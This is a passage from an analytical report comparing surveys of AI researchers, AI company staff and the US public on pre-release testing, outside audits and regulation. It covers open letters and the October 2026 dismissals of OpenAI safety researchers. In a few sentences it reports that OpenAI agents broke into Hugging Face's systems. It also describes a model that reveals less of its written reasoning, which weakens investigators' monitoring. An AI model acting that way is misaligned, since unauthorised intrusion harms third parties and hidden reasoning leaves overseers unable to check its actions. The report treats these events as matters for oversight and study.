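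Researchers gave their highest scores, above 2, to non-governmental scientific organisations and to a hypothetical intergovernmental research body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They gave the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, whereas the US public gave the UN only 1.06. The public rated the US military higher than researchers working in the United States did, at 1.56 compared with 0.73. The 0.73 comes from just 56 people, because each respondent rated only a few organisations, but the difference is large.

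This could matter for current proposals such as the American AI Security Act, which would send models to the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask about that agency, but researchers who rate the military at 0.73 may not welcome it as an examiner, even if they favour outside examination. They might be happier with a scientific body. A survey question that uses only the term "third party" can't show how support depends on who the examiner is.

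Researchers had moderate trust in most Western technology companies. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored relatively well, while Facebook ranked last among the American firms with both researchers and the public. These scores are seven years old, and the companies have changed a lot since then. OpenAI had announced its move away from a purely non-profit structure only a few months before the survey.

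Public opinion may have moved closer to the researchers' view of international bodies since 2018. In a poll of US adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers and international bodies, although one in five trusted nobody. The comparison with 2018 is loose, because it is easier to trust an organisation's advice than to trust it with power, and because the institute campaigns on AI risk.

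Researchers and the public also differed on which problems companies and governments most need to manage. Researchers rated preventing critical failures, such as an AI system causing a power cut that lasts for days, as slightly more important than the public did. They rated making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" as significantly less important than the public did. Researchers may take concrete failures more seriously than broad aspirations, in which case they might respond more favorably to a question about a specific test than to one about safety in general.

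### Regulation and confidence in companies

Pew's data are five years newer and deal with regulation directly. In the chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), McClain, Kennedy and colleagues report that 56% of the experts worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much, as did about six in ten US adults. 21% of experts and 16% of adults were unsure, which leaves roughly a quarter of each group more worried about too much regulation.

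The two groups gave similar answers even though they felt very differently about AI. Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. So people can want more regulation without being gloomy about AI. One expert at a nonprofit told Pew that too much regulation would leave the country behind, but that having no guardrails at all "is wild".

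Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (53% of experts and 62% of the public). Most also had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly (55% of experts and 59% of the public).

Someone who distrusts both companies and the government could favor independent auditors because they belong to neither, or could expect companies to choose lenient auditors and the government to fail to notice. Pew didn't ask about this, so its figures don't show which view is more common.

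Sixty percent of experts at colleges and universities distrusted companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Experts in the second group could work for any private business, so the 39% figure doesn't measure opinion inside frontier developers. Experts in both sectors held similar views of the government's ability to regulate.

Among the 2023 specialists, respondents inside and outside the AI companies rated model audits equally highly, although the split described above might suggest that academics would support outside audits more strongly than people in industry. People can evidently want audits for reasons other than distrust, for example because a good audit would help a company prove that it has been careful.

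"Regulation" is also a broad term. Pew's experts were highly concerned about inaccurate information (70%), impersonation and the misuse of personal data. A respondent who wanted the government to go further might have been thinking of privacy law or rules on deepfakes, without ever considering tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. The experts' answers are also unweighted, and McClain and colleagues say the results represent only the experts who responded.

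### Benefits, worries and responsibility

The UCL survey found a much wider gap between researchers and the public. Eighty-seven per cent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the UK public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Nine per cent of the researchers thought the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

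The 87% combines the 54% of researchers who saw more benefits than risks with the 33% who saw them as roughly equal, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Only 13% of the UK public saw more benefits, according to Santa Cruz Works' *AI’s Promise and Peril*, which summarises a *Nature* article on the survey.

Such optimism isn't evidence of low support for testing. Most people believe medicines do more good than harm, and they also want new ones to go through trials before doctors prescribe them.

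O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), who grouped respondents by how they perceived AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, at 40.9%, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. People in this group have the clearest reason to want a check before release, because they expect a lot from the technology and also think it could do serious damage. But the analysis classified perceptions of AI, not policy preferences.

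The same is true of a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. When asked to choose, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI. Somebody has to assess a system to know whether its balance is acceptable, but that could be the developer, a regulator or the market. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, which might affect how they would answer the 2023 statements, since those were all about "AGI labs". A researcher who considers that label marketing could reject the premise and still want companies to test their models.

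Four in ten of the UCL respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it, Tech Brew reports. Testing takes time, so this is some evidence that many researchers would tolerate a delay for it. The half of the sample who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour rapid development.

The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 answers. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe caused by AI, made up 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues see these results as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term and speculative risks.

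The result is more ambiguous for pre-release testing. Malicious use, the most common worry, is one of the main things that dangerous-capability evaluations and red teams look for, so it fits the case for testing quite well. But Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding of the answers, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the worries concentrate on what happens after a model leaves the lab, and that this matches calls from technology optimists to regulate the use of AI instead of its development. A researcher who worries about criminals may want police to pursue them, or may want the developer to make the model less useful to them. Few respondents gave enough detail to show which. Only 4% named regulation as their main worry, and that category included people who feared too much of it.

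Asking people for their greatest worry can also understate their other worries. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Half put the probability at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. This is compatible with the UCL result, because someone can believe there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fake news, which is already here.

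Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an existential-risk perspective. Sceptical researchers may also skip a future survey on audits if its questions sound as though safety advocates wrote them, and the results would then overstate support.

Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. The project's full report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), lists among its main findings that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for safe use. "The people who create AI systems" could mean a company or its individual engineers, and the public, at least, distinguishes between them. When YouGov asked Britons about AI systems that had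 gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during testing, 56% held the company most responsible and 14% the individual researchers or engineers.

Holding creators responsible is also different from requiring them to test. A court can order a company to pay for harm even if no one examined the model beforehand. Liability gives the company a reason to test, but the company still decides how thoroughly to do it and whether to involve outsiders.

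Most of the UCL respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, a term the questionnaire didn't define. If it means that anyone can download the model, this preference could accompany either stronger or weaker support for testing and audits. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so checking it before release becomes more important. But outsiders can study such a model freely, so a researcher might see openness as a substitute for a formal audit.

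The researchers surveyed did support firm limits on companies. More than 65% of them wanted some constraint on the text and images that companies use to train models, either explicit permission from creators or a way to opt out. Among academics, 47% chose explicit permission, compared with 37% of the UK public. However, a quarter of the public said "don't know", compared with only 5% of the researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about half of each group wanted explicit permission.

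### Regulating AI systems with subjective experience

Dreksler and colleagues gave researchers and the public the same statements about what developers and governments should do, which makes their comparison unusually direct. But the statements covered only AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that experience the world from their own point of view, for example by seeing, hearing or feeling pain. The median researcher thought there was a 1% chance that such a system existed in May 2024, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100.

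| Statement about AI systems with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should begin implementing safeguards now | 68% agree | 85% agree |
| Governments should regulate immediately | 41% agree, 40% disagree | 66% agree |
| Governments should never regulate | 78% disagree | 70% disagree |
| Governments should ban such systems | 66% disagree | 31% agree, 41% disagree |
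| Developers should never choose to build such systems | 17% agree, 59% disagree | 41% agree, 31% disagree |
| Such systems are more dangerous to humanity than others | 46% agree, 25% disagree | 59% agree, 14% disagree |

The share wanting immediate regulation was 25 percentage points higher among the public than among researchers. Each respondent saw seven of the fourteen statements, chosen at random, so only about 290 researchers judged the one on regulation, but the gap is well beyond sampling error.

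Quoting the 41% as researchers' support for regulating AI would be a mistake. Researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate these systems, even more firmly than the public did, so much of the dispute seems to be about timing. Someone who thinks there's a 99% chance that such systems don't exist yet can reasonably think that rules for them can wait. That reason for waiting doesn't apply to frontier models, which already exist, and a few months later most of Pew's experts feared that the government would do too little about AI in general.

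The statement on safeguards, that developers should act early against possible harm, is the closest to testing. But Dreksler and colleagues note that it did not specify the risks or who might suffer them. Some respondents may have been thinking of protecting people from the AI system, and others of preventing people from harming the system. Developers could do both without testing the system before release or using an outside auditor.

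### How much support for audits to expect

These answers allow only a rough estimate of researchers' support for audits. Between 56% and 68% of researchers took the more cautious position on research priority, pre-publication review, early safeguards and the adequacy of regulation. A majority would therefore probably agree that companies should test frontier models before release and let outsiders audit them. Agreement as high as the specialists' 98% seems unlikely, particularly given the 59% for pre-publication review.

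Support for audits might well be higher than 59%, though. Audits would mostly burden a few large companies, which many researchers distrust, while pre-publication review would take up the respondents' own time. The models that auditors would examine have also become far more capable since the last of these surveys closed in October 2024. Tech Brew notes that even the UCL survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

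There are also reasons to expect less support from technical researchers. They know how easily a benchmark can mislead, and some may doubt that anyone can yet audit a frontier model properly. Others may fear that rules written for the largest companies would also apply to university groups or people who release open models. Doubts about audits don't necessarily lead to opposition, though, since specialists have questioned the quality of audits and still rated them highly.

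The surveys provide even less evidence about views on compulsory audits, although the low trust in both governments and the military suggests that the choice of auditor would matter a lot. It is unclear whether researchers would support such audits less than the public would. They were nearly as worried as the public about weak regulation in Pew's surveys, but much less keen on immediate regulation in the survey on subjective experience.

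A fairly cheap survey could resolve much of this uncertainty. It would ask a random sample of conference authors whether they agree with the 2023 audit statement, with "AGI labs" replaced by a more neutral term. Half of them could see a version that names the auditor and says that each audit would delay a release by a month.

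## What AI company staff say

Company staff would have to run the tests, answer auditors' questions and deal with any delay, so their views are relevant to whether testing and audits would work. The 2023 survey offers the most direct comparison, because both the 25 people from AI companies and the specialists from elsewhere responded anonymously to the same statements. Most of the other evidence comes from open letters and individual employees' public statements. It is more recent and involves far more people, but is harder to interpret.

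### The 25 company respondents

Across all 50 statements, company staff had a mean agreement score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues report that company staff differed significantly from both other groups, and suggest that people closer to the technology support the practices more.

That result is weaker than it looks. The team used a Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first of the pair has the higher score. With 25 company respondents and 13 academics, this count, U, could be at most 325, but the paper reports 325,295. The test must therefore have treated some 1,700 ratings as independent, although they came from 38 people who each gave about 45. Someone who rates one safety practice highly will probably rate others highly too, so a few enthusiastic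 employees could account for much of the difference, though company staff may well be keener than academics.

Scores on individual statements are more interesting, because company staff weren't keener on everything.

| Labs should... | Company staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify affected parties before deployment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
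| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Company staff also gave a lower score than everyone else to pausing development if a lab detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.4 compared with 1.9), but not to model audits.

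None of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant, partly because the researchers tested so many. In 50 tests, a few p-values are likely to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that required the smallest p-value to be below about 0.001.

The largest gap between company staff and academics on a government's role is 1.0 point, on notifying a state actor. As a rough calculation, if answers within each group have a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of the difference between 25 company respondents and 13 academics is √(1/25 + 1/13), or about 0.34. The gap is then about 2.9 standard errors, which chance alone would produce roughly once in 300 comparisons. That would be significant if a researcher had chosen this question in advance, but not if they had picked it out of 50 afterwards.

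The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the survey doesn't establish that company staff are warier of governments. It doesn't rule this out either, and Schuett and colleagues warn that tests on such small groups may miss real differences.

If the pattern is real, company staff were happy for other researchers to examine their models but less happy about reporting to a government or having to pause. That would make sense, because employees know what their company would lose by pausing and may doubt that rivals would pause too. The high score for scrutiny by other labs is more surprising, because a rival could copy their work. Company staff may have pictured respected colleagues at another lab, while academics may have pictured companies going easy on one another.

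These 25 people were specialists in safety and governance, so their answers are weak evidence of the views of the engineers who train the models or the managers who set release dates. Many of the people who now work at these companies joined after the survey closed.

### What the open letters asked for

Staff have since signed several open letters about AI risk. The requests in the three best-known letters were quite different, and only one letter was mainly about a measure that involves testing.

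| Letter | Date | Signatories from AI companies | Employers | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn" | 4 June 2024 | 13, current and former | OpenAI (11) and Google DeepMind (2) | Protection for employees who raise concerns about risk |
| Letter on California's SB 1047 | September 2024 | More than 100, current and former | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, among others | That the governor sign the bill |
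| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | More than 1,000 | Leading AI companies | A government-backed slowdown of frontier development |

According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), "A Right to Warn" argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society. It also argued that financial incentives push companies to avoid effective oversight. This reasoning would also support outside audits. Less than two weeks before "A Right to Warn" appeared, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had made voluntary commitments in Seoul to assess their models' risks.

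The signatories wanted companies to drop agreements that stop employees from criticising them over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other channels have failed. The anonymous concerns would go to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signatories didn't ask for auditors, and they gave the independent organisation no role in examining models.

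They had good reason to want special protection, because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal activity and the law didn't yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. If no law requires a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities, an employee who reveals that it skipped the test isn't reporting illegal activity. In a reply also carried by Computer Weekly, OpenAI said staff could speak up through an anonymous hotline, question sessions with the board and a safety committee.

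The SB 1047 letter comes closest to endorsing the measures that the 2023 specialists judged. Its signatories wrote that it was feasible and appropriate for companies to test whether their most powerful models can cause severe harm. They wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, which would have required safety testing and outside audits, but he vetoed it later that month. Some signatories worked for companies that had opposed the bill.

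The signatures are stronger evidence than agreement with a one-line statement, because the signatories backed a specific text that would have had legal force. But they backed the bill as a whole, so someone could have signed because of the testing duties and only tolerated the audits, or cared most about another provision.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" has many more signatories but much less to do with audits. Staff signed it after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the letter called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, the OpenAI researcher who coined "pacing" in this sense, described the letter as a request to the US government.

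The thousand or so signatories of this letter shouldn't be counted as staff who support audits. A slower pace would leave more time for testing, and somebody would presumably have to check that companies kept to it, but a person could sign the letter because they think current audits are mostly for show.

### What a signature can show

Wang put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they were about 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. Her post appears in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Her guess implies a total of about 13,900 to 17,300 employees. The total depends heavily on who counts as a frontier lab employee, since Google and Meta each employ far more people than this and most of them never work on a frontier model. There is no agreed headcount to check her guess against.

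Even the exact percentage of staff who signed a letter would not be enough to work out how many agree with it, because some supporters may be unwilling to put their names to it. If 9% signed, for example, the share who agree could be 90% if one supporter in ten was willing to sign, or 18% if half were.

Someone who doesn't sign a letter may disagree with it, agree with most of it but dislike one sentence, think letters are useless, or never have seen it. People who feel strongly are more likely to sign and to ask their friends to sign. Survey researchers know whom they invited and can consider what those who didn't respond might have thought, but letter organisers rarely know how many people read the text and declined.

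Fear of retaliation probably lowers the numbers. Six of the 13 people who signed "A Right to Warn" did so anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter mentions a history of retaliation across the industry. Two months earlier, OpenAI had dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

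Staff can also feel pressure to speak out, since it may be awkward not to sign a letter that most of their team has signed. Some staff have also criticised their employers quite freely. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company does, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and a third safety researcher, Mikita Balesni. Two of them say the dismissals were related to their contact with outside evaluators.

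Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had examined internal records to find out how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces.

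Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, gave a similar account. He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

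Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for work and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove it. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI denies that any of the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, it said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It also told NPR that they had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

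The Wall Street Journal later reported more of the background. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI started a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff suspected the three of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had hired him on contract to help analyse the Hugging Face records. The security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, a messaging app. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

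Greenblatt denies having leaked anything confidential to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from it first. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to build models whose written reasoning humans can't see. Investigators had relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what they were doing in the Hugging Face attack, so such models could make later investigations much harder, whoever carried them out.

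Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. But the two sides disagree about less than it first appears. If the mishandling went "beyond" the work with an outside evaluation group, that work was presumably part of it. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. A company can sincerely want outside auditors and still dismiss an employee it believes told them, or their associates, too much, but it can also use confidentiality as an excuse to get rid of a critic.

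Either way, other employees may become more cautious. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in which the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties. His report is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, but the worry is plausible even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees who don't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal can't easily tell which conversations are safe. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

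### Agreement on audits, disagreement on terms

In their letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed third-party auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. They also wanted the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

An unnamed research leader at OpenAI wrote in a staff memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. Mowshowitz was pleased, but pointed out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it was true. He thought that only evidence that is hard to fake, such as showing over time that employees can work with outsiders without harming their careers, could settle whether the support was real. Respondents to the 2023 survey could also have expressed support they did not feel.

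In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI staff disagreed about how much access to give METR. Korbak raised concerns inside the company that METR wouldn't get enough. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR ended up with a limited inquiry. Both Korbak and Glaese were working on an outside investigation that OpenAI had agreed to, so they could easily have given the same answer to a survey asking whether labs should commission third-party audits.

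Glaese's concern extends beyond OpenAI. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, it told its employees to share information with them, except about model architectures. These are the internal designs that OpenAI suspected its researchers of leaking.

Outside investigations can also change what staff think. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, told The Wall Street Journal that METR's report on OpenAI's agents had shocked him. Days later he resigned and publicly warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Employees of one company know little about what goes wrong at another, so they may learn as much from a published audit as the public does.

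On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. But the three dismissed researchers considered the terms a retreat from the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Balesni recalled that auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he wrote that he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

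Under the audit's terms, Apollo's team may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

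OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some restrictions are reasonable, since a company can't let every employee decide alone which secrets to share. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued that interviews with employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Under Apollo's terms, an engineer who isn't on the approved list can't discuss doubts about OpenAI's safety claims with the assessors in any depth without the company knowing. "A Right to Warn" had asked for a way for employees to contact independent experts anonymously.

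## How the public answers on the same measures

In American polls from 2026, majorities of 59% to 89% supported testing AI models and having outsiders review them before release. Support tended to be lower when the question named the government as the tester, included an opponent's argument or let people say they weren't sure.

Three of these polls included questions similar to the statements that the specialists judged in 2023. Verasight, a polling firm, surveyed US adults on its own behalf. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) covered only Republican voters, and the polling company Morning Consult conducted it for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. *AI Toplines* (2026) covered likely voters of all parties, and the AI Policy Institute wrote and ran the survey itself.

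| Measure | Who answered, when, and who ran or sponsored the survey | Wording | Answers on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 51 specialists, April–May 2023, Schuett and colleagues | Labs should "run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities" | Five degrees of agreement, "I don't know" | 98% agree (86% strongly), 0% disagree |
| Testing | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026, AI Policy Institute | A bill would make companies "conduct safety tests before releasing these systems to the public" (arguments for and against included) | Support, oppose, not sure | 71% support, 13% oppose, 16% not sure |
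| Testing | 750 Republican voters, 8–10 May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation | "Independent security testing should be required by law for the most advanced AI systems" | This, voluntary testing by companies, or no testing standards | 71% required, 17% voluntary, 12% none |
| Outside review | The same specialists | Labs should "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models" | As above | 98% agree (84% strongly), 2% disagree |
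| Outside review | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June 2026, Verasight | Companies must have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | Strongly support, support, oppose, strongly oppose | 89% support (53% strongly), 11% oppose |
| Outside review | The same Republican voters | Companies must undergo "independent third-party audits to verify their systems are secure" and pose no major national security risk | Two degrees of support, two of opposition, unsure | 85% support (50% strongly), 7% oppose, 8% unsure |
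| Outside review | The same likely voters | Companies would have to submit their most advanced models for "government safety review" before release | This, voluntary review, not sure | 65% required, 22% voluntary, 14% not sure |
| Stopping a model | The same specialists | Labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | As above | 92% agree (75% strongly), 4% disagree |
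| Stopping a model | The same US adults | The federal government could block a release if the system "is found to pose a risk" | As above | 80% support (45% strongly), 19% oppose |
| Stopping a model | The same Republican voters | If national security experts find a serious threat, the government could "delay public release until those risks are addressed" | Yes, no, not sure | 81% yes, 8% no, 10% not sure |
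| Any binding standards | The same likely voters | Companies would have to build in safety measures, including guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control | This, no regulation, not sure | 78% standards, 8% no regulation, 14% not sure |

### What the wording changes

Neither Verasight's question on independent review nor the specialists' statement on audits mentions a drawback. The AI Policy Institute included objections in several of its questions. Before judging the bill on safety tests, for example, people read that opponents thought it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Of those asked, 71% supported the bill and 13% opposed it.

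The question that produced the 78% figure gave two benefits of standards, preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, and no drawbacks. Yet *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, describes its central questions as presenting regulation with the counterargument. The report also claims that every oversight measure tested won at least 65% of Republicans, but the institute's own figures are 62% for required government review and 61% for government-led safety standards. Both are still comfortable majorities, so the exaggeration bears more on the institute's reliability than on voters' views.

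Answers to a forced choice also depend heavily on the alternative. Given a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems and no regulation, 63% of likely voters chose the ban, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safeguards. So the 78% who preferred standards to no regulation weren't necessarily endorsing those particular standards, and many probably just wanted some regulation. The 65% to 22% preference for required over voluntary review is more informative because both options involve checking the model.

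Americans for Responsible Innovation had reason to hope for a high number. Rocco announced the results for the organisation in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, and mentioned that it had written to the White House that week to recommend mandatory testing. Before the audit question, respondents answered one question about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, and two that described President Trump's interest in safeguards. These questions may well have made Republican voters more receptive to audits. However, in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Verasight found 87% support for independent review among Republicans without asking such questions first, so the framing probably didn't create the majority.

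Support is very high even in some polls that mention a drawback. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 US adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, the Korean journalist 최 reports in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. In that poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

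This result doesn't settle the Unjournal reviewer's question of whether the specialists would still support audits that delayed releases. In the same poll, 47% wanted to slow the development of powerful AI so that people could assess its safety, and another 30% wanted to pause it, so over three quarters of respondents saw slower development as a benefit. A question about trade-offs needs to name a drawback that people would mind, such as a delayed medical tool or higher prices. Support for an independent standard also isn't necessarily support for outside audits, because a company could meet the standard by doing the testing itself.

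Other polls from the autumn asked about regulation in general, so they are a poor substitute for questions about testing and audits. In Georgia, 82% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). In a national Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

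Democrats and Republicans barely differ on specific measures. Verasight found that 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans favour independent review, and the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of each party support the bill on safety tests. Republicans seem to dislike the word "regulation" more than the idea of checking models. Comparisons between specialists and the public should therefore use specific measures where possible.

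### How strongly people feel

Fairly similar shares of specialists (98%) and the public (89%) favour outside review, but the difference is larger when strength of feeling is included. The specialists' mean agreement score for third-party audits was 1.8.

A similar score for the public requires giving numbers to Verasight's answers, with 2 for "strongly support", 1 for "support", −1 for "oppose" and −2 for "strongly oppose". Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports 53%, 36% and a combined 11% opposed. The calculation therefore has two limits:

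- If every opponent chose "oppose", the mean is (2 × 53 + 36 − 11) / 100 = 1.31.
- If every opponent chose "strongly oppose", the mean is (2 × 53 + 36 − 22) / 100 = 1.20.

In every age group, more opponents chose the milder answer, so the true figure is probably close to 1.3. The figure rises with age, from about 1.1 among adults under 30 to about 1.5 among those 65 and over, which is still well below the specialists' score.

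About half of the gap between the public and the specialists comes from opponents, and half from weaker enthusiasm among supporters. Without opponents, the public's mean is 1.6 and the specialists' is 1.9. Among supporters, six in ten members of the public chose the stronger answer, compared with almost nine in ten specialists.

In the poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, Republican voters scored about 1.4 on compulsory audits. That score excludes people who were unsure, just as Schuett and colleagues excluded "I don't know" answers. Two differently worded polls therefore give similar results.

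The comparison is still rough, partly because Verasight offered no neutral answer. A poll by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov gives some idea of how many people might have chosen one. In that poll, 14% were neutral on whether the White House should vet AI systems for safety, while 82% wanted it to and 4% were against (Mitchell, 2026, *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans*).

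If 14% of Verasight's respondents had also chosen a neutral answer, and none of them were strong supporters, the public's score would still be well below 1.8. It would fall to about 1.1 if the 14% would otherwise all have been mild supporters, and rise to about 1.4 if they included all the opponents. A score of 1.8 requires at least 80% of people to choose the strongest answer.

The scale labels also differ. The specialists' second option was "somewhat agree", while Verasight's was "support". Someone with a firm view might choose "support" over "strongly support", so counting "support" as 1 may understate how strongly the public feels.

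A bigger problem is that Verasight asked about a legal requirement, while the specialists judged a norm for companies. If the specialists had judged a law, their score might have been lower and the gap smaller. The surveys are also three years apart.

A gap of about half a point is unsurprising, given who goes into AI safety work. It may mean that public support is easier to change, for instance if a popular product were delayed, but none of these polls tested that.

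### Who gets to stop a release

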